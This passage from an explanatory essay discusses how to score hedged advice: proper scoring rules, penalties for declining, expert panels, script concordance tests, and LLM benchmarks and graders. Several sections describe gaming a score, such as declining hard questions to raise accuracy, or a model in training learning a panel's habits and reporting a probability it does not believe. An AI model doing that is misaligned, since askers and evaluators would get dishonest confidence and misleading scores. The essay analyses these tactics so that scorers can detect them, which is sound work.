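If y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, both lines equal y − (q − y)². This is a reward for being right minus the Brier score, the proper combination Damani and colleagues used. The derivation gives the Brier score a practical meaning, as a summary of how well a stated confidence serves users across all levels of caution. Averaging the original penalties without rescaling them gives the earlier proper rule that penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence.

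Wu and colleagues first tried stating a random threshold with each training question. The threshold barely changed how often the model declined to answer, and it declined too often even when told that any risk was acceptable. They then trained Qwen3 4B, a small model, to state its confidence, using the averaged reward. The table shows results on 100 very hard maths problems.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
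|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, rewarded only for right answers | 36.1% | 0.56 | 0.79 | 0.52 |
| Qwen3 4B, averaged reward | 39.5% | 0.18 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| GPT-5, asked for its confidence | 68.0% | 0.16 | 0.71 | 0.21 |

The small model had much less knowledge than GPT-5 but was better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones. This skill carried over only partly to SimpleQA, where the model was right 5.8% of the time. Its calibration error there was 0.46, down from 0.82 before training. Its Brier score was 0.34, worse than the 0.058 it would have scored by giving every answer a confidence of zero.

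The method can also flag single claims as uncertain, which helps when deleting one would make the answer incoherent. In one version, the model stated its confidence in each step of a solution, and training used the lowest as its confidence in the whole solution. Its score for telling right steps from wrong ones rose from 0.62 to 0.79. An adviser could likewise give the job advice and mark only the claim about regret as doubtful.

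### What counts as declining

In most of these experiments, a model declines with a set phrase such as "I don't know". Advisers decline in many other ways, such as saying "it depends", sending the asker to a lawyer, listing options without choosing, or leaving the matter out, as CURE trains a model to do with doubtful claims.

The rule for spotting refusals can change the results. When Moon stated the threshold but didn't prescribe a form of reply, 12.7% of replies openly declined in the first sentence, and another 7.7% declined without saying so in the first sentence. For one reasoning model, a grader who judged the content of replies counted 20% as refusals, while a rule based on set phrases counted 1%.

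A scorer of advice can start from a fixed list of questions and record, for each one, whether a reader could take a forecast or a choice from the reply.

| Reply | Code | What the scorer does |
|---|---|---|
| "It will probably raise again" | Answer | Scores it at 0.70 |
| "It depends on the market. If that holds, probably" | Conditional answer | Scores it if the market holds, otherwise voids it |
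| "It depends" | Declined | Applies the cost of declining |
| "See a lawyer about the clause on competitors" | Referral | Credits what the lawyer's help is worth, less the fee and delay |
| "You could take it, stay, or ask for a rise" | No choice made | Scores any claims about the options and records the missing choice |
| "How much have you saved?" | Pending | Codes the reply that follows the asker's answer |
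| Nothing on the question | Silently declined | Treats it as declined |

One answer can receive several codes. For example, an adviser might answer one question by saying the firm will probably raise again, and refer another, about the contract, to a lawyer. "No choice made" shouldn't carry an automatic penalty, because setting out the options may be the best response to a question about the asker's values. But if the asker wanted a recommendation, an adviser who only sets out the options has declined to give one.

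As with hedges, two people should code the replies independently before anyone knows the outcomes. Where the two coders disagree, the scorer can compute the results under both codes.

### When the asker must act anyway

Scoring a refusal at zero makes sense in an exam, where leaving a blank does no harm. But if the job offer expires on Friday, the asker has to accept or reject it with or without advice. Suppose declining costs c points. Answering is then better when

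(p − t)/(1 − t) > −c

which means when

p > t − c(1 − t)

At t = 0.75, a penalty of 0.2 for declining lowers the threshold to 0.70, and a penalty of 1 lowers it to 0.50. If the penalty is 3, the same as for a wrong answer, the threshold falls to zero and the adviser should always guess.

The penalty for declining can be based on how well the asker would do unaided. If the asker would be right with probability g, a declined question scores (g − t)/(1 − t). The adviser's threshold then becomes g, so it should answer whenever it is more likely to be right than the asker would be alone. For an asker who would toss a coin, g is 0.50, and declining loses 1 point when t is 0.75.

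A referral can be worth more than zero. *Knowing When to Quit* (2026), a study of when models should stop reasoning, treats the reward for stopping as the value of whatever happens next. Suppose a lawyer would be right about the contract 90% of the time. At t = 0.75, referring the asker is worth 0.60 points, or 0.40 after subtracting 0.20 for the fee and delay. The adviser should then refer the asker unless the adviser is more than 85% sure of the answer. The credit should apply only if the lawyer could answer the question and the asker could see one by Friday. A lawyer is unlikely to know whether the firm will raise more money, so "see a lawyer" should earn no credit as a reply to that question.

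### Declining in order to look good

The adviser with the five claims can raise their accuracy from 73% to 95% by answering only the question they are surest about. The table shows how this adviser would fare under different scores. The last two columns give the expected points per question at t = 0.75.

| What the adviser answers | Accuracy on answers | Declining is free | Declining costs 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
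| All five | 73% | −0.08 | −0.08 |
| Top three | 85% | 0.24 | −0.16 |
| Top two | 92.5% | 0.28 | −0.32 |
| Top one | 95% | 0.16 | −0.64 |
| None | Undefined | 0 | −1.00 |

Scoring by accuracy alone favours the adviser that answers the fewest questions. In Moon's results at t = 0.5, models told to reply with an answer or "I abstain" were 82% accurate but answered only 7% of the questions. Applying a threshold to the same models' recalibrated confidence gave 71% accuracy on 46% of the questions. With declining worth half a point, the threshold method gained 0.092 per question over always declining, while telling the models they could abstain gained 0.025.

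One remedy is to fix the coverage by requiring a confidence for every question, including those the adviser would rather skip, and comparing advisers on the 60% of answers they are most confident in. All five strategies in the table then have an expected accuracy of 85%, as they should, since the adviser knows the same things in each case. Fixed coverage is good for comparing what advisers know, but it can't show whether they decline at the right time. An adviser facing five unanswerable questions still has to answer three.

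A stated penalty for declining does test that judgement. In the last column, the adviser does best by answering everything, although skipping the 0.50 claim would score the same. But the result depends heavily on the size of the penalty. If it is too low, the adviser can still avoid hard questions by declining, and if it is too high, the adviser goes back to guessing. A scorer should base the penalty on the asker's situation, set it before seeing any answers, and publish the coverage next to the score.

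Neither remedy is enough if an adviser can hedge so heavily that it asserts nothing. "The firm could well raise again, though it may not" is neither right nor wrong, so a careless grader might give it a score of zero and still count the question as answered. The scorer can prevent this by asking readers what probability they take from the reply. If they say 0.50 and the threshold is 0.75, the scorer counts the reply as declining to answer and applies the penalty for declining.

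With the Brier score, the scorer can instead fill in every declined question with a default probability b, such as the forecast readers made before they saw the advice. An adviser who believes p and declines then scores worse than one who answers honestly, by (p − b)² on average. With a default of 0.50, the average penalty for declining is 0.20 when p is 0.95, 0.04 when p is 0.70, and zero when p is 0.50. Refusing to answer and saying "it may or may not" both score 0.25, so the adviser gains nothing by choosing one over the other.

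## Using an expert panel in place of the truth

Every score described so far compares the adviser's probability with an outcome. In the job advice, the claim about raising again has no outcome yet, and the recommendation to take the job will never have one. A scorer who can't wait can ask a panel of experts, such as 15 people who invest in young companies, and use the panel's judgement as a proxy truth, a stand-in for the outcome.

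The scorer can use the panel's majority verdict, keep the full spread of votes, or have the experts write a rubric listing what a good answer should and shouldn't contain.

### Verdicts, votes and rubrics

A scorer using a majority verdict marks a claim true if most of the panel accept it. *Patient-Facing AI Chatbot Treatment-Direction Advice in Orthodontic Health Communication* (2026) compares 160 chatbot replies with the majority view of an expert panel. ChatGPT matched the majority in 33 of its 40 replies and Gemini in 15 of 40. The experts agreed only moderately, and according to the study, their majority view should not be treated as an absolute clinical truth.

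Scoring against a majority verdict measures how often an adviser gives the experts' most common answer. It leaves out the size of the majority, which is a serious flaw when scoring hedges. If eight of the 15 investors expect the firm to raise again and seven don't, the verdict is "true", and an adviser who said "definitely" gets a better Brier score than one who said "probably".

Keeping the spread of votes solves that problem. Suppose 11 of the 15 investors expect the firm to raise again, a share s of 0.73. The scorer can compare the adviser's probability q with that share:

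score = (q − s)²

The score measures how closely the adviser's confidence matches s, the share of investors on the expert panel who voted yes. "Probably" at 0.70 scores 0.001, and "almost certainly" at 0.95 scores 0.047. Averaging the adviser's Brier scores against each investor's vote would rank advisers the same way, because it only adds s(1 − s), which the adviser can't affect.

However, a vote split measures how much the investors disagree, which can differ from how unsure each of them is. If all 15 investors think the firm has a 0.70 chance and each votes for the more likely outcome, the vote is 15 to 0 and the target is 1. An adviser who says "probably" then looks underconfident despite agreeing with everyone on the panel. The scorer can avoid this by asking each investor for a probability and averaging the replies. Vote shares are better suited to the recommendation, which has no probability.

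A rubric covers the whole answer, so it can catch omissions that a check of individual claims would miss. The investors might award 8 points for mentioning that the new salary is half the old one and 5 for saying that the next funding round is uncertain, and subtract 6 for promising that the firm's shares will be valuable. A grader then checks which criteria each answer meets. The score measures whether the answer contains what the experts wanted. Like UNCLE, though, a yes-or-no criterion about uncertainty records whether an answer expressed doubt but not how much.

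The weights can matter as much as the criteria. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo, 2026) describes a test by Ismail and colleagues in which models scored 80% to 90% on simple, low-stakes criteria but met only 32% to 42% of the criteria that mattered most for safety.

### The script concordance test

Medical educators have scored people against a spread of expert votes for decades. In a script concordance test, examinees read about a patient, a possible diagnosis and a new piece of information. They then choose a number from −2 to +2 to show how the information changes the likelihood of the diagnosis. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, give the example of a 63-year-old woman with weakness on her left side. An examinee who suspects a stroke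 learns that she uses an oestrogen cream once a day, and has to decide whether a stroke is now more or less likely. (A "script" here is an experienced doctor's organized knowledge of how a disease tends to look and develop.)

The panel answers the same questions, and each answer earns

credit = votes for that answer / votes for the most popular answer

The same format would work for the job advice. The hypothesis would be that the firm will raise money again within 18 months, and the new information would be that it has moved to a bigger office. Some investors might see the move as a sign of growth, others as a waste of cash, and others as irrelevant.

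| Answer | Meaning | Votes out of 15 | Credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | Ruled out, or almost | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | Less likely | 2 | 0.33 |
| 0 | Neither more nor less likely | 6 | 1.00 |
| +1 | More likely | 5 | 0.83 |
| +2 | Certain, or almost | 2 | 0.33 |

Partial credit reflects disagreement among informed people, but small changes in the panel's answers or the scale can change the scores. If one investor switched from 0 to +1, the top two answers would swap places. Seven investors think the move makes a new round more likely, counting both +1 and +2, and six think it makes no difference. On a scale with three answers, "more likely" would therefore earn full credit and "no difference" 0.86. Scores from larger panels are more stable. According to research that Lubarsky and colleagues cite, high-stakes tests need at least 15 panel members, and reliability suffers badly with fewer than 10.

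The formula also rewards examinees for guessing which answer is most popular, whatever they believe. On this question, the investors' own votes would earn them an average credit of 0.77, while someone who correctly predicted their most popular answer would earn 1.00.

The test is also limited for scoring hedges because it measures changes in belief. An adviser who answers +1 might have moved from a probability of 0.10 to 0.20 or from 0.70 to 0.80. A script concordance score can therefore show that an adviser overreacts to news, but not whether a "probably" in a written answer should have been a "possibly".

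### Always answering "0"

Lineberry and colleagues found that an examinee who knows no medicine would outscore most real examinees on one test by answering "0" to every question, but that test's panel had only eight members. Lubarsky and colleagues repeated the calculation on three published tests with panels of at least 15.

| Test | Average examinee | Random answers | Always "0" | Standard deviations below average for always "0" |
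|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 35.8 | 52.2 | 0.7 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 35.9 | 53.2 | 1.7 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 42.6 | 51.7 | 2.2 |

On the radiation oncology test, always answering "0" scored slightly higher than the average clerk (51.6), a medical student on a hospital placement. On the other two tests, it scored well below the average but still far above random guessing. Real examinees showed no sign of using the trick, since they chose "0" no more often than the panels did.

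Custers (2018) points out in *The script concordance test*, a reply to the study, that a partial version is more realistic. An examinee can answer the questions they are confident about and put "0" for the rest. Suppose someone matched the average resident, a doctor in specialist training, on half of the radiation oncology questions and answered "0" on the other half. Residents averaged 71.2, so this examinee would score about 62, which is above the overall average.

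Lubarsky and colleagues propose limiting the number of questions on which "0" is the panel's most common answer. The radiation oncology test had 22 such questions, which the researchers removed one at a time. The score for always answering "0" fell more than two standard deviations below the average only when six were left. They suggest keeping such questions below 10% of a test, although their calculations for this test put the limit below 7%. The test's internal consistency fell only slightly, from 0.90 to 0.87.

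But the repair leaves the test covering less of the subject, and it removes many of the questions that test whether an examinee can recognize irrelevant information, which is a large part of good judgement. Custers adds that students who take such tests repeatedly would notice that "0" is rarely the best answer and start avoiding it. Likewise, in the job example, if the scorer dropped every piece of news that most investors would ignore, an adviser could safely treat everything it heard as important.

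### Language models on the test

In a 2025 paper in *NEJM AI*, McCoy and colleagues turned the script concordance test into a benchmark for language models. They collected 750 questions from ten sets used in different countries and specialties. They compared the models' answers with those of 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists).

The study tested ten models. PcMED Project's summary of it, *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, gives these scores for five of them.

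| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| o3 | 67.8% |
| GPT-4o | 63.9% |
| o1-preview | 58.2% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 55.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview | 52.1% |

Models built for step-by-step reasoning matched or beat the students on several of the sets but did worse than senior residents and attending physicians. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and 0 too rarely. Human examinees in the three tests above, by contrast, tended to avoid the ends of the scale. McCoy told ICT&health (2025), in *Study: AI falls short in clinical reasoning despite exam success*, that models are nowhere near ready to assess patients safely by themselves. According to the article, the models also tried to justify irrelevant details that experienced doctors would quickly dismiss.

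This suggests that training a model to reason at length makes it commit too strongly. An early version of the study, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?* (2025), calls it surprising that o1-preview, a reasoning model, scored lower than GPT-4o, which isn't one. But o3, also a reasoning model, scored highest. The low scores also need a baseline. Always answering "0" scored 52% to 53% on the three older tests, about the same as Gemini 2.5 Pro on these 750 questions. That comparison is rough because the questions differ. The score for always answering "0" on the 750 questions would show how much skill a score of 52% represents.

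*Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included the 750 questions in a suite run on 61 models, including later ones such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview. Its main ranking combines the questions with 18 other tests, so a high rank is only weak evidence that a model does well on script concordance.

In *ER-Reason*, Mehandru, Garg and colleagues (2025) tested newer models on 787 questions in a similar style from 194 real emergency cases. Two physicians answered each question and a third settled disagreements. The researchers measured each model's agreement with this consensus using a form of kappa that penalizes large gaps more than small ones. GPT-5.2 scored 0.68 both with and without extended reasoning. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.65 with it and 0.66 without.

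The tendency to commit varied by model. Claude judged that new evidence changed a diagnosis 737 times with extended reasoning and 418 times without it. GPT-5.2 made that judgment slightly less often with extended reasoning, 323 times compared with 354. So the overreaction that McCoy and colleagues found is not a general effect of extended reasoning.

The two physicians gave exactly the same answer only 52.6% of the time. Settling their disagreements gave every question a single target but hid which questions were hard. If one physician chose +1 and the other chose 0, a model that chose +1 could lose points even though it agreed with one of them.

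### HealthBench and its graders

Real advice comes in sentences, which experts can grade with a rubric. HealthBench, a test from OpenAI, contains 5,000 health conversations with criteria that physicians wrote. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for harmful content. A language model usually does the grading, so OpenAI collected physicians' judgements to check its grades.

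*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of those judgements. In each, a physician decided whether a response met one criterion. The judgements covered 29,511 cases, and the physicians disagreed in 22.5% of them.

Some physicians were harsher than others, but this explained only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. The choice of criterion explained 15.8%, and the remaining 81.8% depended on the particular case or on chance. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. A scorer therefore can't expect to fix a divided panel by dropping its strictest members.

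For a subset of 8,526 cases, a separate group of physicians had recorded why the conversation was uncertain, if it was.

| Source of uncertainty | Disagreement | Odds compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | 1 |
| Genuine medical ambiguity only | 13.4% | 1.01 |
| Missing context or unclear wording | 28.0% | 2.55 |

Missing information more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while real medical ambiguity made no detectable difference. The physicians were voting on whether a response met a criterion, and they can easily agree that a response handled an open question well even though the question remains open.

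To score a hedge, the scorer has to ask the panel how uncertain the claim itself is. Using the graders' agreement to measure how confident the advice should have been would, in these cases, set almost the same target for ambiguous medical questions as for settled ones, and reward advisers for sounding equally sure about both.

The result also suggests filling in missing facts before the panel votes. If the investors don't know whether the asker has savings, some will assume savings and others will assume none, and the vote on taking the job will partly reflect those guesses. An adviser who says "it depends on your savings" would then look evasive compared with either group. To avoid this, the scorer can state the savings in the question or have the investors vote once for each possibility.

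Better questions would remove only part of the disagreement. The recorded reasons explained about 3% of the variation in whether physicians disagreed. Another weakness is that 94.1% of cases had only two graders. If 70% of all physicians would pass a response, two chosen at random would agree 58% of the time, and the case would then look settled even though physicians are split.

Physicians disagreed least on the group of criteria about hedging (19.2%) and most on the group about asking for more context (30.0%). This is encouraging for using experts to judge whether a hedge was appropriate, but the physicians answered only yes or no and didn't judge whether "probably" was too strong.

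### Giving better experts more weight

A panel usually gives every member one vote. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a method that gives more weight to experts who do well on questions with known answers. The investors might estimate how many months passed between the first and second funding rounds of 20 past start-ups. For each start-up, they give three figures, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being too high.

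If an expert is well calibrated, about 5% of the true values will fall below the low figure, 45% between the low and middle figures, 45% between the middle and high ones, and 5% above the high figure. Cooke's method compares these expected shares p with the actual shares s:

I = Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ / pᵢ)

If the expert is well calibrated, 2N × I for N questions approximately follows a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. The expert's calibration score is the probability, under that distribution, of a value at least as large as the one observed. This is roughly the chance that a well-calibrated expert would do at least this badly.

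| Investor | Below low | Low to middle | Middle to high | Above high | Calibration score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0.62 |
| C | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0.0001 |

The method multiplies this calibration score by another that rewards narrow, informative ranges. It can also give no weight to experts whose calibration score falls below a cut-off. Investor C, whose ranges missed the truth half the time, would have almost no influence, however confident C sounded. The panel's forecast is the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions.

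This method makes sense for the claim about raising again, because past start-ups provide similar questions with known answers. The same answers would let the scorer correct the average score for the panel's error rate. However, with only twenty questions, the weights will partly reflect luck. Experts who are good at estimating funding dates also may not be good at judging whether this firm's product will sell. The method can't be used for the recommendation, because nobody can write test questions with known answers about whether people should have taken jobs.

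### Model graders and hedged answers

Experts are expensive, so a language model often applies their rubric or compares an answer with their verdict. This introduces a bias against hedges. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) tested five graders on answers that people had already marked right or wrong. The researchers added phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" without changing the content. The table shows the share of 844 correct GPT-4 answers that each grader accepted.

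| Grader | No hedge | With a hedge |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% | 47.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% | 91.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 82.6% | 77.4% |
| GPT-4-turbo | 86.5% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% | 73.7% |

GPT-4-turbo was a partial exception. It accepted slightly more of these answers when they were hedged, but it also marked hedged answers down when choosing between two. Hedging hardly affected human judges, who were 87.3% accurate on plain answers and 87.0% accurate on hedged ones, although they graded only 100 of each.

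The bias was large enough to reverse a ranking. When Llama 3 70B compared answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model, it picked the stronger model's answers 58.6% of the time. That share fell to 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to the stronger model's answers.

All five graders date from 2024 or earlier. Newer ones may do better, but the five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested in 2026 still preferred unhedged errors to hedged ones. Neither test included GPT-5 mini, the main grader in Medmarks, so how it treats hedges is still unknown. A scorer can check any grader by adding hedges to answers with known verdicts and counting how many verdicts change.

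The safest remedy is to remove the hedge before giving the claim to the grading model, and score the confidence separately. This doesn't work for rubric criteria about the hedge itself, such as whether the answer states that the next round is uncertain. For those, the scorer should compare the model's grades with human grades on a sample.

Replacing the experts with models altogether creates a different problem, because a model's replies agree too readily. Five replies from one model are closer to one opinion repeated than to the opinions of five experts. *How does AI perform compared to human expert panels in medical Delphi studies?* revisits a study in which 24 pathology experts rated 180 statements and reached agreement on 78.3% of them. The researchers put the same statements to three models five times each. Each model's replies agreed on a larger share of the statements than the experts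 did, and at Llama 3's most predictable setting, its replies agreed on all 180.

In *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery*, İyigün, Dünki and colleagues found a related weakness. The models they tested ranked proposed reporting standards in roughly the same order as surgeons did, but tended to approve of everything. This made it hard to tell accepted standards from disputed ones, and someone scoring hedges needs a panel most when claims are disputed.

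### Predicting the panel

When a panel's verdict stands in for the truth, a proper scoring rule rewards the adviser for predicting that verdict, whether or not the panel is right. Suppose an adviser has good data showing that the firm will probably raise money again, and puts the chance at 0.90. The adviser also knows that investors distrust this kind of firm, and sees only a 0.20 chance that most of the panel will agree. Scored against the panel's verdict, an answer of 0.90 has an expected Brier score of 0.65, and an answer of 0.20 has an expected score of 0.16. Lower Brier scores are better, so the adviser does best by giving the asker a probability that the adviser doesn't believe.

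An adviser can do this without knowing anything about the particular panel, by repeating the conventional view. A language model in training could do it even more easily, by learning the panel's habits from thousands of scored answers. Hints about the experts' thinking can also help. When Mehandru and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 a physician's reasons for each judgement, its agreement with the panel rose from 0.68 to 0.80. They note that the reasons may have helped partly by pointing the model to the facts the physicians considered important.

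To detect copying, the scorer can include questions that most experts are known to have gotten wrong. An adviser who shares the panel's mistakes on those is probably following expert opinion. Keeping the votes secret and changing the panel's members make its habits harder to learn, but neither helps against an adviser who sides with the conventional view.

### How good is informed consensus?

The main argument for panels is that informed consensus is the best evidence available when there is no outcome. Experts know things the scorer doesn't, and they can judge advice by what was knowable at the time, so a sound recommendation doesn't lose marks for bad luck. Script concordance scores also tend to rise with training. On the radiation oncology test, for example, residents scored almost 20 points higher than clerks.

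That rise is weaker evidence than it looks, because trainees who spend years with senior doctors will come to think like them, whether or not the senior doctors are right. Experts also don't always agree with their own earlier judgments. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists looked at the same borderline breast biopsies twice and reached the same diagnosis only 53% of the time.

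Custers thinks answers on a test of reasoning should be judged by whether they are defensible. He sees giving the most credit to the most popular answer as a mild form of the fallacy that whatever most people believe is true. He also considers it unfair to deny students marks for an answer that some experts gave when the test cannot show that those experts were wrong. He would keep the script concordance test for teaching but not use it to decide who passes.

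A scorer could follow this reasoning by giving full credit to any answer with at least two votes. In the bigger office example, four of the five answers would earn full marks, so the score would be fairer to minority opinions but almost useless for ranking advisers. A panel is more reliable for rejecting bad advice than for choosing among good advice.

Expert consensus is also more trustworthy when the experts have been able to learn from how past cases turned out. Investors eventually learn which firms raised more money, but people rarely learn how a job they turned down would have gone. A panel also can't recognize when an adviser knows more than its members do. This is already a concern in medicine, where Brodeur and colleagues found in 2026 that OpenAI's o1 outperformed physicians on several sets of written cases. A score based on physicians' majority opinion would count some of o1's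 better answers as errors.

The investors' votes can still show whether "on balance" was about right in the adviser's recommendation to take the job. A vote of 9 to 6 would support the phrase, and a vote of 15 to 0 would suggest it was too weak. For the claim about raising again, the scorer can use the panel's average probability for now and replace it with the outcome after 18 months. The outcome will also show how accurate the panel was.

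## Using other answers in place of the truth

Asking 15 investors to judge every piece of job advice would be slow and expensive. Using other answers to the same question is cheaper. A scorer can ask the same adviser again and see whether the answer changes, or compare the answer with those of other advisers. Repeated answers from one adviser can show whether its hedges are sincere. Answers from several advisers can also show how accurate the hedges are, but only under conditions that advice often fails to meet.

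### Asking the same adviser again

A language model picks its words partly at random, so its answer to a question can vary. If 14 of 20 replies to the same question say that the start-up will raise money again, the sample agreement is 0.70, which fits "probably". Marker internal confidence relies on the same kind of agreement. Repeating the question is less suitable for people, who remember what they said last time.

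The share of sampled replies that give the most common answer tends to be higher than the model's actual probability of giving that answer. If a model is evenly split between two answers, one of them will usually lead by luck in a sample of ten, and the leader's share averages 0.62 instead of 0.50. *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by using half of the replies to find the most common answer and the other half to measure its share. Its framework, Sem-ECE, treats that share as the model's confidence and computes the calibration error.

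The researchers asked five commercial models questions from three tests, 50 times each. GPT-5.4 grouped the replies that meant the same thing, and they compared these with known answers. The table shows calibration errors for three of the models on SimpleQA and on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions.

| Test and model | Accuracy | Error of stated percentages | Error of sample agreement |
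|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA, GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.52 | 0.18 |
| SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| SimpleQA, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| Last Exam, GPT-5.4 | 10.1% | 0.68 | 0.45 |
| Last Exam, Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5% | 0.46 | 0.44 |
| Last Exam, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 15.1% | 0.79 | 0.52 |

Sample agreement had a lower error than the stated percentages in 12 of the 15 combinations of model and test, but the errors were still large. On SimpleQA, Claude Opus 4.6 gave its most common answer 83.5% of the time on average but was right on only 48.2% of the questions. Wang and colleagues point out that a model can give the same wrong answer in every sample.

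Sem-ECE needs an answer key, but a scorer without one can still check whether a model's hedges match how much its sampled answers agree. *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* introduces Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, which trains models to make the two match. The researchers collected ten answers from the model to each of 5,654 trivia questions and measured what fraction of its other answers were compatible with each one. They then added a hedge based on that agreement, such as "possible" for 0.40 to 0.55 and "very likely" for 0.80 to 0.90, and trained the model on its own hedged answers without needing to know which were right.

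The faithfulness score is 1 minus the gap between the confidence that the wording expresses and the level of agreement among the model's sampled answers. The average gives high and low levels of agreement equal weight, and a model scores about 0.5 if its hedges are unrelated to how much its answers agree. OLMo2 13B, a small open model, scored 0.52 before training and 0.78 afterwards. Asking the untrained model to express its uncertainty raised the score only to 0.58. The training lowered accuracy on the main test from 23.6% to 21.9%.

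Some of the resulting answers were sincere but odd. In more than half of its test answers, the trained model proposed something and called it impossible or almost impossible, although most listeners would prefer "I don't know". For example, it wrote that it was "almost impossible" that Roger Michell directed the film *Two of Us*.

Faithfulness measures whether a model's stated confidence matches the consistency of its answers, so a model that gives the same wrong answer every time and calls it certain gets a perfect score. The paper acknowledges that its trained models can still be confidently wrong. A developer could also raise the score by making a model's answers less varied, so that it repeats one answer without hedging.

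Agreement between sampled answers is a poor measure of a model's confidence in a forecast. A model that is unsure of a fact tends to give different answers when asked repeatedly, but one that puts a firm's chance of raising more money at 0.70 may write "it will probably raise again" all 20 times. These replies don't contradict each other, so the agreement is 1 and "probably" looks too weak by comparison. The scorer can instead convert the hedge in each reply to a probability and average the results, but this shows only whether the model is consistent.

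### Correcting for a proxy's mistakes

A second adviser's verdict on a claim may be wrong, but a scorer who knows how often this happens can use a simple formula to remove the effect of the mistakes from the average score. Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adapted this formula from methods for training programs on mislabelled data.

The formula uses two error rates. Let a be the share of false claims that the second adviser marks true, and b the share of true claims that they mark false. Let T be the ordinary score for the stated probability if the claim is true, and F the score if it is false. The surrogate score is then

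- [(1 − a) × T − b × F] / (1 − a − b) if the verdict is "true"
- [(1 − b) × F − a × T] / (1 − a − b) if the verdict is "false"

In one example, an adviser gives a claim a probability of 0.70, for a Brier score of T = 0.09 if the claim is true and F = 0.49 if it is false. A second adviser wrongly says "true" 20% of the time and wrongly says "false" 10% of the time.

- A verdict of "true" gives (0.8 × 0.09 − 0.1 × 0.49) / 0.7 ≈ 0.033.
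- A verdict of "false" gives (0.9 × 0.49 − 0.2 × 0.09) / 0.7 ≈ 0.604.

If the claim is true, the verdict is "true" 90% of the time, and the average score is 0.9 × 0.033 + 0.1 × 0.604 = 0.09. If it is false, the average is 0.2 × 0.033 + 0.8 × 0.604 = 0.49. These averages match the Brier scores the adviser would have received from the truth, so advisers still get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Without the correction, an adviser who was 95% sure of a claim would get the best expected score by reporting 0.865, the chance that the second adviser marks it true.

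A single claim's score can fall outside the 0 to 1 range of ordinary Brier scores. A claim held at 0.95 scores −0.13 if the verdict is "true" and 1.16 if it is "false". Only averages over many claims are meaningful, and a poor proxy makes even those noisy. For 100 claims held at 0.70, of which 70 are true, the second adviser's mistakes give the average score a standard deviation of about 0.02. With error rates of 40% and 30%, the standard deviation would be about 0.06, as large as the gap between the informed and uninformed advisers in the first section. When the two error rates add up to 100%, the verdicts provide no information about the truth and the formula divides by zero.

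Guessing the error rates makes the score improper. Suppose the scorer assumes that the second adviser wrongly says "true" 10% of the time, when the real figure is 20%. An adviser who believes 0.70 then does best by saying 0.74, and one who believes 0.10 should say 0.21. If the scorer assumes 30% instead, the same two advisers should say 0.65 and 0. For the claim about raising again, a scorer could measure the rates by asking the second adviser about past start-ups whose later funding is on record, as long as the adviser doesn't already know what happened to them.

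### Estimating the error rates from agreement

Liu and Chen also show how to estimate the error rates when no answers are known. Several advisers judge many similar claims, and the scorer records how often one adviser marks a claim true, how often two both do, and how often three all do. If a share s of the claims is true, these frequencies should be

- one adviser: s(1 − b) + (1 − s)a
- two advisers: s(1 − b)² + (1 − s)a²
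- three advisers: s(1 − b)³ + (1 − s)a³

With 60% of the claims true and the error rates from the example, the frequencies are 0.62, 0.502 and 0.441. Liu and Chen prove that only one combination of s, a and b fits such frequencies if the scorer knows whether more than half of the claims are true. Without knowing this, the scorer couldn't tell honest advisers from advisers who all reversed their verdicts. If every adviser always says "true", the equations give a = 1 and b = 0, so the verdicts are worthless and everyone scores zero.

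The proof assumes that the claims are similar and independent of each other, that each adviser has the same error rates and reporting habits on all of them, and that one adviser's mistakes don't make another's more likely.

Real forecasts don't fully meet these assumptions, but the scores can still be useful. Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, applied surrogate scores and four similar methods to 14 sets of human forecasts. For each question, they averaged only the forecasts of the ten best-scoring people, or of the best-scoring tenth if that was more. With all five scores, these averages were consistently more accurate than four standard ways of combining everyone's forecasts. So comparing forecasters with each other can identify good ones before any outcome is known. But these forecasters had made their predictions before anyone applied the scores,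 and had no reason to game them.

### Rewarding answers that help predict others

Surrogate scoring with estimated error rates is a form of peer prediction, a family of methods that score an answer by its relation to other people's answers. Paying people simply to agree doesn't work well. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, describes two people who earn a reward if they label a picture identically. Someone who recognizes an Iberian lynx does better to write "lynx", because the other person probably won't know the species. Scoring advisers against a panel tempts them in the same way to give the conventional view.

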